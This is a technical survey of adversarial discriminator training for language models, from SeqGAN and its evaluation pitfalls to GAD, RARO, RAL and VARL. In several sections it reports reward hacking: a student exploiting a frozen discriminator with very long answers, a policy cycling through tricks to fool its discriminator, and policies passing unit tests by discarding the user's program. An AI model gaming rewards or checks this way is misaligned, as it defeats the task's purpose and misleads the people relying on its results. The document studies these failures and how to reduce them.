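Yu and colleagues started adversarial training from a generator already trained by likelihood, rather than from random weights. They trained the discriminator on the generator's samples, then alternated between updating the two. If they updated the generator many times for each discriminator update, the discriminator fell behind and its rewards became misleading. SeqGAN was a small-scale version of the LessWrong commenter's proposal to add an adversarial phase after likelihood training.

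### Why SeqGAN seemed to win

In one test, Yu and colleagues created an artificial language by generating 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens from an LSTM with random weights, which they called the oracle. They could then compute the exact probability that the oracle would produce each of a trained model's samples. The average negative log-probability, where lower is better, was 8.74 for SeqGAN and 9.04 for likelihood training.

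In another test, 70 experts on Chinese poetry judged whether poems were written by people or machines. They thought SeqGAN's poems were written by people 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the likelihood-trained model's poems and 60% for poems that people had written.

Neither test penalises a model for writing the same thing over and over. In the oracle test, this follows from the formula. With p for the oracle's distribution and q for the model's, the score is

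−E_q[ log p ] = KL( q ‖ p ) + H(q)

where H(q) is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its variety. A model can therefore improve its score by becoming less varied, even if that takes it further from the oracle. Suppose the oracle writes one sentence half the time and two others a quarter of the time each. A perfect copy of the oracle scores 1.04, while a model that writes only the first sentence scores 0.69 and appears to be better.

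The poem test had a similar weakness, because people who rate one sample at a time can't tell how much of the real distribution a model leaves out (Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly, 2018, *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*).

Many later text GANs relied on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences in a generated sentence also occur in real text. A model can get a perfect BLEU score by repeating one good sentence. In *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models*, Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2019) trained RankGAN, a successor to SeqGAN, on image captions. It beat likelihood training on BLEU, 0.376 to 0.334, but its captions resembled one another much more. On a measure of distance from real text that reflects both quality and variety, RankGAN scored 3.57 and likelihood training scored 1.97 (lower is better). The researchers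 stopped each GAN's training at its best BLEU score, which may have reduced the variety of RankGAN's captions.

### Sweeping the temperature

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) made the comparison fairer by varying the temperature, a setting that controls the trade-off between quality and variety in generated text. A temperature of τ raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The model then makes fewer odd choices but repeats itself more.

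Lowering the temperature was enough to beat the GANs on SeqGAN's own test:

| Model | Score on the oracle test (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

The model in the last row has the best score in the table, but it is useless because it writes the same sequence again and again.

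Earlier papers had compared each GAN with a likelihood-trained model at a single temperature. Caccia and colleagues found that a generator's entropy dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began, much as it would if the temperature were lowered. The earlier papers had therefore in effect compared a GAN at a low temperature with a likelihood-trained model at the normal one.

They next compared models on news sentences, using BLEU for quality and Self-BLEU for variety. Self-BLEU measures how much a model's samples overlap with one another, so a lower score means more variety.

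| Source of the sentences | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Real news | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood training, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The likelihood-trained model beats LeakGAN on both measures. Its sentences are better than SeqGAN's but less varied, so we can't tell from this one temperature which of those two models is better. Caccia and colleagues therefore plotted quality against variety at many temperatures. At every level of variety they compared, the likelihood-trained model could produce better sentences than the GANs.

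Lack of tuning does not explain why the GANs did worse than likelihood training. Caccia and colleagues built their own GANs by combining improvements from several papers, and tried 300 settings for each dataset, compared with 50 for likelihood training. Their best GANs had a long phase of likelihood training and the smallest learning rate, which suggests that they did well by staying close to the likelihood solution.

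Semeniuta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using different measures. They tried up to 100 settings per model and retrained the best one seven times. No GAN was convincingly better than the likelihood-trained model, and adversarial training consistently hurt performance. The GANs' results also depended heavily on the random seed, so papers that reported only their best run made GANs look better than they were.

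*Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models* (Tevet, Habib et al., 2018) measured how adversarial training changed SeqGAN's predictions of real text. On Wikipedia text, SeqGAN scored 1.85 bits per character after likelihood training and 1.99 after the adversarial training that followed (lower is better). The best language models of the time scored 1.19. The increase makes 100 characters of real text about 16,000 times less likely under the model. Some loss is unsurprising because GANs don't train for likelihood, but Tevet and colleagues also thought the samples had become slightly worse.

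### Training without a likelihood phase

Skipping likelihood pre-training had produced even worse results. Tevet and colleagues estimated that an earlier GAN trained this way scored 3.31 bits per character (lower is better). Guessing evenly among all 27 characters would score 4.75.

At DeepMind, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, got much further with a model they called ScratchGAN. Its discriminator is a recurrent network that scores the text after every token. If D_t is the estimated probability that the text so far is real, the reward is

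r_t = 2 · D_t − 1

which lies between −1 and 1. A discriminator of complete sentences gives a randomly initialised generator almost no guidance, because it can easily reject every sentence. ScratchGAN's generator can earn some reward for a plausible opening even if the sentence later falls apart.

Each token also gets discounted credit for later rewards. The best settings for news used a discount factor of 0.23, so a reward three tokens later counted for only about 1% of its value. The generator therefore learned mostly from the discriminator's immediate reward for each token, although other discount factors also gave good results.

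The other main changes were large batches of 512 or 768 sequences and regularisation of the discriminator. Large batches average out some of the noise in REINFORCE. Regularisation, which here included randomly switching off some of the discriminator's inputs and penalising large weights, keeps the discriminator from memorising the training sentences.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues added these changes one at a time and measured the Fréchet embedding distance, which compares the distribution of vectors representing real sentences with that of vectors representing generated ones. Large batches helped most, and regularisation also helped substantially. Together with smaller changes, they cut the distance from 0.084 to 0.015. The experiment doesn't show how much the per-token rewards contributed, because the starting model already had them.

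Training was also stable. Across 50 random seeds, the distance averaged 0.018 with little variation, and no run diverged or collapsed onto a few outputs. However, the model was not trained entirely from scratch. It used GloVe word vectors, which other researchers had computed from a large body of text, so it started with some information about which words are similar.

On news, ScratchGAN did worse than the likelihood-trained model on perplexity but slightly better on the embedding distance. Its perplexity was 154, meaning that its predictions of the next word of real text were on average as uncertain as an even choice among 154 words. The likelihood-trained model's perplexity was 42 and an untrained model's was 5,725. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues took the better embedding distance as a sign that ScratchGAN's sentences were more coherent overall, though less correct in their details.

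Part of this split may come from model selection. "Training Language GANs from Scratch" picked the version of ScratchGAN with the best embedding distance on held-out text and the likelihood-trained model with the best perplexity, so each had an advantage on its own measure. Neither model wrote well. One of ScratchGAN's news sentences ends "our families are coming from a friend of a family".

### The adversarial generator in ELECTRA

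Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested an adversarial generator in *ELECTRA*, but their goal was a network that understands text, to compete with BERT, a model that learns by predicting hidden words. In ELECTRA, a small generator replaces about 15% of the words in a real passage with its own guesses, and a discriminator decides whether each word is original. After training, developers discard the generator and keep the discriminator.

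This setup resembles a GAN, but the generator normally trains by likelihood to predict the missing words and isn't rewarded for fooling the discriminator. In the adversarial variant, the generator trained with REINFORCE and a learned baseline. When it guessed a word wrong, its reward was −log(1 − D), the same formula as in GAIL, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the word is original.

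The adversarial generator predicted 58% of the hidden words correctly, compared with 65% for a likelihood-trained generator of the same size. It also put most of its probability on a single word at each position, so the discriminator learned from less varied mistakes. That discriminator still beat BERT on language-understanding tests but did worse than one trained with the likelihood-trained generator, so Clark and colleagues kept likelihood training. *Pretraining Text Encoders with Adversarial Mixture of Training Signal Generators* (2022), which uses a similar method, also trains its generators to predict hidden words.

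Clark and colleagues note that their variant is not strictly a GAN, partly because a correct guess counts as original text. It also fills in all the gaps at once instead of writing from left to right. But it still isolates one part of the problem, because the generator received a separate reward for each word and had real text around every gap, which made each reward easy to trace to the choice that earned it.

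### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Noisy rewards have the most support. If the discriminator is optimal, D/(1 − D) equals p/q, the ratio of a sentence's probability in the real data to its probability under the generator. Korbak and colleagues' distribution-matching methods weight samples by the same kind of ratio, and de Masson d'Autume and colleagues point out that using it as the reward turns REINFORCE into likelihood training:

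E_q[ (p/q) · ∇ log q ] = E_p[ ∇ log q ]

The two sides are equal on average, but training estimates them differently. Every real sentence in the dataset contributes to the update on the right, but a real sentence contributes on the left only when the generator produces it. If the generator produces a sentence once in a million samples, that sentence causes one enormous update per million samples, on average. So with this reward, even a perfect discriminator only leads to the same solution through noisier updates.

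An imperfect discriminator might be more useful than a perfect one. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues suggest that it can generalise and give sensible scores to sentences missing from the training data. Their embedding-distance results are consistent with this, but they didn't test it separately.

The ELECTRA experiment suggests that delayed rewards are only part of the difficulty. Even with a reward for each word, the adversarial generator was less accurate than one trained by likelihood. Clark and colleagues attribute this to the inefficiency of reinforcement learning with so many possible words. Likelihood training gives the model the right word, whereas the adversarial generator has to find it by trial and error in a vocabulary of about 30,000.

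Generators also repeatedly left out parts of the real distribution, a problem called missing modes. SeqGAN's successors wrote repetitive captions, and ELECTRA's adversarial generator favoured one word per gap. Learning from samples may partly cause this too, since REINFORCE can only reinforce words that the generator tries, and a word rewarded early is then sampled more often. ScratchGAN's 50 stable runs show that severe collapse is avoidable, although language-model scores still indicated that its text was less varied than text from likelihood training.

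The discriminator's task may have been too easy for generators with random weights to get started, but that doesn't explain why pre-trained ones such as SeqGAN lost. The task can also be too hard. ELECTRA's discriminator learned best from a generator a quarter to half its own size. When Clark and colleagues trained the generator fully before the discriminator, the discriminator sometimes learned almost nothing unless it started from the generator's weights.

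Exposure bias, the problem that motivated text GANs, turned out to matter less than the difficulties of adversarial training. It should hurt likelihood training most on longer passages, where mistakes can accumulate, yet Caccia and colleagues found that likelihood training still did better than GANs on their long-text test. The texts in that test were single news sentences, so the finding may not extend to whole pages.

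### Would scale have rescued text GANs?

ScratchGAN's generator had at most a few hundred units per layer. The model learned from separate sentences instead of longer documents, and each run took between one and five days on a single GPU. The experiments compared text GANs with likelihood training at roughly this size and didn't test whether a much larger GAN would catch up.

More scale might have helped GANs train language models from scratch. Large batches and a regularised discriminator had already helped image GANs, and both helped ScratchGAN. Its discriminator quickly overfitted a small dataset, so more text would probably help too. "Training Language GANs from Scratch", the paper that introduced ScratchGAN, proposed more powerful architectures as a next step. Gwern argues that researchers abandoned image GANs too early, and part of his evidence is that BigGAN became more stable with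 more data.

Likelihood training also improves with scale, so a GAN would have to improve faster to catch up. Larger batches reduce noise slowly, because halving the random error of an average takes four times as many samples. Making a text model bigger also doesn't provide the advantage of image GANs that matters most here, a gradient that flows from the discriminator into the generator. A fair test would train both kinds of model at several sizes with the same data and compute, then sweep the temperature at each size to see whether the gap narrows.

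Some recent work comes close to trying again but changes an essential part of the problem. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) trains GANs built from transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but they generate images in a compressed, continuous form. *A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN* (2025) generates text with a 24-layer version of GPT-2, but still trains the GPT-2 part with a likelihood objective. *MIXAR* (2026), a language model that represents text as pixels, adds a GAN only as a second stage of training. Even then, the GAN runs diverged within 200 steps unless the researchers continually adjusted the weight of the adversarial loss.

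## Can a discriminator trained alongside the model teach it from demonstrations alone?

A discriminator trained alongside the model can teach it from demonstrations alone, at least for small models. In several experiments since 2025, training with a discriminator that kept learning improved a pre-trained policy more than SFT on the same reference answers did. The gain was large on mathematics problems, where a program could check the answers, and one or two points in open-ended chat, on a scale scored by another model. Most of these experiments used reference answers that were better than the policy's own, which is the best case for imitation.

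### A first attempt in 2023

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried adversarial training on pre-trained models in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*. Their discriminator, itself a language model, learned to distinguish expert demonstrations from the policy's responses. PPO used the discriminator's score as the reward, in place of a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The policy received the prompts but never the demonstrations.

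They fine-tuned two versions of Pythia, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and had three people grade the answers to 30 prompts as good, average or bad. Each step up from the untuned model's grade counted as one point. The best adversarial run gained 5 points over the 30 prompts and the best RLHF run gained 1, while every SFT run lost points. GPT-4 also gave an adversarial run the highest score on 200 other prompts.

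Five points over 30 prompts is a small difference, and a coherent answer could count as good under the grading rules even if it was factually wrong. Zhang and colleagues worked with a single GPU and tried only a few settings by hand. They also tested a smooth approximation to sampling, which lets the discriminator's gradient reach the policy, but the policy collapsed into repeating one token or ending its answer immediately.

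They also recognised a flaw that APO shares. The discriminator's loss still rewards it for distinguishing the policy's answers from the demonstrations, even when those answers are good. To counter this, they trained the discriminator on much less data than the policy.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

At Microsoft Research, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used a discriminator for distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a stronger teacher. Their teacher, GPT-5-Chat, provides text but no token probabilities, so the usual method is SFT on its answers. Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) adds a discriminator that starts as a copy of the student, with an extra layer that outputs a single score D. For a teacher's answer y and a student's answer y′ to the same prompt, the discriminator's loss is

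loss = −log σ( D(x, y) − D(x, y′) )

This is the Bradley-Terry loss of an ordinary reward model, except that the teacher's answer always counts as the winner. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO uses their scores as rewards, with a very small KL penalty. The discriminator then trains on the same eight answers, each paired with the teacher's.

Training starts with a joint warm-up of one pass through 200,000 prompts. The student trains by SFT on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learns to tell those answers from the student's. Two passes of adversarial training follow.

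The table gives scores for two of the five students. GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt and graded the student's answer against it, so a score of 50 apparently means the two answers were equally good. The LMSYS prompts come from the same collection as the training data, and the others from different collections.

| Model | LMSYS | Dolly | SelfInst | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B student, before distillation | 48.7 | 47.6 | 48.3 | 49.1 |
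| 7B student, SFT | 49.2 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 49.5 |
| 7B student, GAD | 50.8 | 48.5 | 50.1 | 51.4 |
| 14B student, before distillation | 50.0 | 49.1 | 49.4 | 50.0 |
| 14B student, SFT | 50.6 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 49.7 |
| 14B student, GAD | 52.1 | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Teacher | 51.7 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.9 |

GAD beat SFT for all five students on all four sets of prompts. In almost every comparison, human annotators also preferred GAD's answer more than half the time and the other model's less than 30% of the time.

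It's odd, though, that the 14B student scored higher than its teacher on every set, since a perfect imitator would only equal it. Length may explain some of this. On LMSYS, the student's answers averaged 439 tokens after GAD, compared with 319 after SFT and 329 for the teacher, and GPT-4o was told to consider the level of detail when grading. The extra length also means the student's answers still differed from the teacher's in a way that a good discriminator should have picked up.

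The choice of checkpoints may also have inflated the scores. Chi and colleagues saved the model every 50 steps and reported the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those of acceptable length, apparently without using a separate set of prompts to choose it. The best of many noisy scores is usually too high. They chose the SFT models the same way, but this kind of selection helps whichever method's scores fluctuate more.

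GAD also used more computation than SFT. Both made the same number of passes through the data, but GAD has to generate eight answers per prompt and train a second network of the student's size. For the 14B student, GAD took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs. But more SFT might not have matched GAD's results, since another pass of SFT made the model slightly worse in the SPIN experiments.

### Freezing the discriminator

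Chi and colleagues also tested whether the discriminator has to keep learning. They gave a student one pass of SFT, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward for training the student further. After about 300 steps, the student began to exploit it, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, there was no sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps.

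Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, derive a formula that helps explain this. If τ is the teacher's distribution and π the student's, the ideal discriminator's score is

D(x, y) = log( τ(y | x) / π(y | x) ) + c(x)

The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average. In their example, the teacher writes answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20% of the time, while the student does the reverse. A's score is then higher than B's by log 16, or about 2.8.

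As the student writes A more often, an updated discriminator narrows this gap, and the gap reaches zero when the student also writes A 80% of the time. A frozen discriminator keeps A ahead by 2.8, so a student with almost no KL penalty would end up writing only A, as in the earlier example with three responses. A real discriminator also makes mistakes on unfamiliar text, and these mistakes are a more likely reason for the 1,300-token answers.

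The formula also shows that, with an ideal, constantly updated discriminator, a plain policy-gradient step in GAD reduces the reverse divergence, KL( π ‖ τ ), whereas SFT reduces the forward one. Chi and colleagues saw the expected difference in a toy problem, where a student that could represent only one peak had to imitate a teacher with several. SFT spread the student's probability over all the peaks, while GAD concentrated it on a part of the teacher's distribution that the student could match.

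The test with a frozen discriminator is strong evidence that discriminators need updating. It is much weaker evidence about the reward models in RLHF, because the frozen discriminator had learned only how one version of one student differed from its teacher.

### RARO's derivation from likelihood

GAD imitates finished answers in conversation. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), which aims to teach a model to reason using expert answers that don't include any reasoning.

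Suppose a policy writes some reasoning z before its answer y. The probability of the answer is then a sum over every possible piece of reasoning:

π(y | x) = sum over z of π(z, y | x)

Likelihood training would raise this sum for the expert's answers, but z has far too many possible values to compute it. RARO instead looks for a reward function r whose RLHF optimum, π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z, makes the expert's answers as likely as possible. The gradient for r is the one from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with a reference model added. It requires only samples of answers from the expert and from the optimum, so RARO avoids computing the sum over reasoning. In practice, RARO uses answers from the current policy in place of answers from the optimum, and trains the policy on r with GRPO.

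Cai and colleagues set r to the probability that a discriminator labels an answer as the expert's. The discriminator is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They call it a "relativistic critic", although it doesn't predict future reward as a critic in reinforcement learning does. They show that rewarding it with 1 for each correct verdict follows the maximum-entropy gradient, so the same reinforcement learning algorithm can train both the model and the discriminator.

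Judging answers one at a time caused trouble as the policy improved. When the policy's answers are as good as the expert's, the best discriminator can only guess, and the policy's reward becomes random. RARO therefore shows the discriminator both answers to a question and lets it pick one as the expert's or declare a tie. In the mathematics experiments, the rewards were:

| Verdict | Discriminator's reward | Policy's reward |
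|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

The discriminator gets a higher expected reward from calling a tie whenever its chance of picking correctly is below 55%. A policy that matches the expert then gets a steady reward of 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1.

The same language model serves as both policy and discriminator, with a different prompt for each, which saves memory. Half of the discriminator's training comparisons use the policy's latest answers, and the other half use answers from a replay buffer of all its earlier ones.

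### RARO on mathematics

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on two kinds of problems whose answers a program can check, but they used the checker only to measure accuracy. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 wrote the reference solutions. DeepMath is a varied collection of harder math problems with known answers.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Iterative DPO repeatedly pairs reference answers with the model's own, much as SPIN does. In RL-Logit, the model generates reasoning and then gets a reward based on the probability it assigns to the reference answer.

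| Training | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4 | 33.0 | 34.2 | 36.9 |
| RL-Logit | 2.2 | 37.7 | 43.1 | 49.3 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 |
| RLVR (uses the checker) | 57.7 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

On Countdown, RARO came within about three points of training with a verifier. On DeepMath with a 7B model, it gained about 60% as much as training with a verifier did.

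The comparison with SFT partly measures the value of reasoning. The reference answers contained no reasoning, so SFT taught the model to answer immediately, and its Countdown score stayed at 40.7 however many tokens it could use. RARO's score rose from 33.1 with 256 tokens to 61.3 with 4,096, as its policy learned to try combinations, check whether the result was too high or too low, and try again. On DeepMath, RL-Logit is a fairer comparison because it also lets the model reason. RARO's lead over RL-Logit grew from 3.6 points at 1.5B to 8.2 at 7B.

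These results are more convincing than GAD's because no other model had to grade the answers. But DeepMath is unusually well suited to learning from demonstrations. Its reference answers are the same ones a verifier would use, and the discriminator receives each one alongside the policy's answer, without labels showing which is which, and can call a tie when they match. Because each problem has one right answer, imitating the reference also means being correct. This isn't true of essays or advice, which can be good without resembling the reference.

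The discriminator learned more than how to match answers. In another test, it ran a knockout tournament among 16 of the policy's answers, without seeing the reference. Submitting the winner raised the 7B model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%.

RARO took 15% longer per step than RLVR on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. On Countdown it also needed more steps, since the discriminator has to learn to recognize correct answers, which a verifier can do from the start. RARO used much more compute than SFT, which ran on 8 GPUs at every model size, while RARO ran on 16 for the smaller models and 32 for the 7B one.

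### RARO on poetry

Poetry has no verifier. Cai and colleagues took about 40,000 published poems, had GPT-5 write a prompt for each, and trained policies to write poems from the prompts. When GPT-5 compared the results with the original poems, it chose the 7B model's poem 25.0% of the time after RARO and 5.9% after SFT.

The policy's win rate was still far below the 50% expected of one that wrote as well as the poets. The test used 256 poems and no human judges. Training was also less stable than in mathematics. The rewards of both the policy and the discriminator oscillated, as did the validation score, although it rose overall. The researchers kept the checkpoint with the highest validation score, so the reported result comes from one of the better points in an uneven run.

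### What RARO needs to work

To see which parts of RARO mattered, Cai and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained the 1.5B model on DeepMath.

| Version | Accuracy | Observed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3 | |
| Separate models for the two roles | 39.4 | |
| No tie option | 38.6 | |
| Answers judged one at a time | 36.9 | Much noisier rewards |
| No reasoning before the verdict | 35.9 | Discriminator called every pair a tie |
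| No replay buffer | 35.4 | Rewards oscillated, then every pair became a tie |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the smallest differences could be chance. The largest differences are enough to erase RARO's lead over RL-Logit, which scored 37.7. Without the replay buffer, the policy seems to have cycled through a few tricks, reusing each one once the discriminator no longer detected it.

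Even in the full method, the discriminator eventually labeled about 70% of pairs as ties, while the policy solved only about 40% of the test problems. Many wrong answers presumably earned the tie reward, which may be one reason RARO performed worse than RLVR.

### Balancing the two networks

GAD's ablations show a different weakness, which is that either network can get too far ahead. The table gives GPT-4o scores on LMSYS.

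| Version | 3B student | 7B student |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47.5 | 49.2 |
| GAD | 48.9 | 50.8 |
| No warm-up for the student | not reported | 49.7 |
| No warm-up for the discriminator | not reported | 49.0 |
| Discriminator about twice the student's size | 47.8 | 50.5 |
| Discriminator judges answers one at a time | 47.9 | not reported |

Without its own warm-up, the discriminator gave the student so little useful feedback that the result was no better than SFT. Skipping the student's warm-up let the discriminator separate the student's answers from the teacher's too easily. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which combines a discriminator with a verifier, also trains the discriminator alone for 20 steps before updating the policy.

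Warm-up may not be enough when the student is much weaker than the teacher. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that GAD gained less than the other on-policy methods it tested. The paper suggests that the discriminator quickly learned to reject all the student's mathematics answers and then could not distinguish the better ones from the worse. Some of the other methods also had an advantage because they received more help from the teacher, such as a score for each of the student's answers.

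GRPO needs the answers to a single prompt to differ in reward, and these differences can be missing even in a successful run. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), which calls the discriminator a critic, measured how much GAD's rewards varied within each group of answers. Depending on the cutoff, about 8.5% or 15% of the groups had nearly identical rewards, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in such groups it can turn tiny, possibly meaningless differences into full-sized updates.

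### Old samples in the discriminator's training

Pfau and Vinyals trained a GAN with a replay buffer and it failed, so RARO's dependence on one is surprising at first. Ma and colleagues at Meta tested old samples in GAD by replacing half of each discriminator batch with the student's recent past answers, while the student still trained only on new ones.

In their two-answer example, suppose the student has caught up with the teacher and writes A 80% of the time, but the stored answers are half A and half B. The discriminator then trains against a mixture with 65% A, and its ideal score still favours A by about 0.8, so the student would overshoot the teacher's 80%. This bias fades if the buffer replaces old answers with new ones, as theirs does. The benefit of the buffer is that the reward changes less from one update to the next, and the discriminator keeps training on mistakes that the student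 has stopped making but could make again.

Using old samples raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points over ordinary GAD training, with the same total number of comparisons. The discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. The experiments used two student models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three AI judges.

They are also the closest thing to an independent replication of GAD, because Ma and colleagues trained on the GPT-5 answers that GAD's developers had released. Their final students scored 1.7 to 5.3 points higher than the untuned models. That gain includes the effect of the initial SFT pass, so it shows that the whole procedure works but not how much the adversarial part contributes.

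### A larger, separate judge

RARO uses one model as both policy and discriminator, and GAD did best with a discriminator the same size as the student. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) scale the discriminator separately from the policy, up to 32 billion parameters. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), shows the discriminator one answer at a time, without the policy's reasoning. The discriminator outputs a single token, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the answer being a reference.

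RAL skips discriminator updates when the discriminator's recent accuracy exceeds a threshold, to keep it from becoming too strong relative to the policy. The discriminator still gets occasional updates so that it can adapt as the policy changes.

On four-digit multiplication, RAL with a discriminator of 1.7 or 4 billion parameters matched RLVR. On a version of Countdown in which the model edits a small Python file, RAL with the 32-billion-parameter discriminator overtook RLVR after 4,000 steps, while SFT reached about 45%. Bou and colleagues trained RAL for longer than RLVR and reported each method's best score on the evaluation problems. So RAL can reach the same accuracy as RLVR, but with more training and, on Countdown, a very large discriminator.

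Larger discriminators helped in RAL but not in GAD. RAL also worked without pairwise comparisons or reasoning by the discriminator, both of which RARO needed. RAL's rule for skipping updates might explain these differences, or its tasks might, since a product has only one correct value. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

### When the references are not from a stronger model

GAD's teacher responses and RARO's Countdown solutions both came from versions of GPT-5, which were far more capable than the students. A student nearly always improves by moving towards the distribution of such answers. The LessWrong proposal was to sharpen an ordinary language model, where the references would often be human writing that isn't clearly better than what the model can already produce.

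Bou and colleagues came closer to that case with abstracts of grant proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The policy had to write each abstract from the proposal's title alone. RAL's abstracts were harder to tell from real ones than those of leading commercial models, both for human scientists and for a panel of language models.

This is good evidence that a discriminator can teach a style that nobody has described in words. It is weaker evidence of quality, because the judges did the same task as the discriminator. An abstract can read like a funded proposal and still describe an experiment that wouldn't work.

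It can also be hard to know what a discriminator has learned to reward. Cai and colleagues report that RARO's discriminator may reward very different answers at different points in training. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) addresses this by limiting the discriminator to a list of named properties of a response. Developers can then see how much each property counts, but the policy can't learn any property of the demonstrations that isn't on the list.

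## Does such a discriminator help where answers can be checked automatically?

A discriminator can help even when a verifier checks the answers, but it mostly improves qualities that the verifier doesn't measure. In one set of experiments, adding a discriminator to RLVR kept bug fixes small, made stories more varied and almost eliminated reward hacking. Accuracy stayed about the same as with RLVR alone, except where the verifier had a loophole. Another method improved accuracy on competition mathematics by 7 points, but in its ablations the adversarial part accounted for only about 2 of them. The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters.

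### Multiplying the two rewards

RLVR rewards any answer that passes the check, however strange it is. A model can fix a bug by throwing away the user's program and writing a new one, and the unit tests will still pass. *Right in the Right Way*, a July 2026 paper from MIT, tries to prevent this with a method called VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning). Like GAD and RARO, it trains a discriminator to tell demonstrations from the policy's answers, but it also keeps the verifier. The reward is

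R(x, y) = c(y) · D(x, φ(y))

Here c(y) is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a person wrote the answer. The function φ selects what the discriminator receives, such as the finished code without the reasoning before it. GRPO then trains the policy on this reward.

An invented example shows why VARL multiplies the rewards instead of adding them. Suppose the policy can use a loophole to pass every check with answers that look nothing like the human demonstrations. Honest attempts look more like the demonstrations but pass only 20% of the time.

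| Strategy | Pass rate | D | Average sum | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the loophole | 100% | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| Try honestly | 20% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

If the two rewards are added, exploiting the loophole earns a higher combined reward even though the discriminator gives it a low score. Multiplying them makes the combined reward low if either score is low, and also removes the need to choose a weight for each reward.

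The researchers say that the product puts correctness first because a wrong answer gets no reward. This is true of single answers, but a policy that is correct less often can still get a higher average reward. A policy that passes 90% of the time with D at 0.2 averages 0.18, while one that passes 50% of the time with D at 0.4 averages 0.20.

The discriminator trains only on policy answers that passed the verifier's check, since its score has no effect on the others. If it also trained on answers that failed, it could do well just by recognising wrong answers, which the verifier already does.

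### How the reward determines the divergence

VARL could also pass the discriminator's output D through a function g before multiplying. The expected reward is then the pass rate times the average of g(D) over the policy's correct answers. With an optimal discriminator, D = p/(p + q), where p is how often a feature appears in the demonstrations and q is how often it appears in the policy's correct answers. The average of g(D) therefore measures how close the two distributions are, and g determines which divergence it uses.

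| g(D) | At D = 0.1 | At D = 0.5 | At D = 0.99 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log( D/(1 − D) ) | −2.2 | 0 | 4.6 | Reverse KL |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 4.6 | One half of Jensen-Shannon |
| √( D/(1 − D) ) | 0.33 | 1 | 9.9 | Squared Hellinger |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | Vincze-Le Cam |

With the log-odds in the first row, a policy's expected reward can fall when it gets more answers right. Suppose 90% of the policy's correct bug fixes are complete rewrites and 10% are small edits, while human fixes have the opposite proportions. D is then 0.1 for a rewrite and 0.9 for a small edit, and the log-odds average −1.76 over the policy's correct fixes. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 60%, the expected reward falls from −0.88 to −1.05.

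The next two functions are always positive (−log(1 − D) is the reward that GAIL uses), but they grow without limit as D approaches 1, so one unusual answer can dominate an update.

VARL uses D itself, which stays between 0 and 1. Its average over the policy's correct answers is

½ − ¼ · sum over features of (p − q)² / (p + q)

The sum is the Vincze-Le Cam divergence, which is zero when the distributions match. In the bug-fixing example, the average is 0.18, and it would reach its maximum of 0.5 if the policy made small edits as often as people do.

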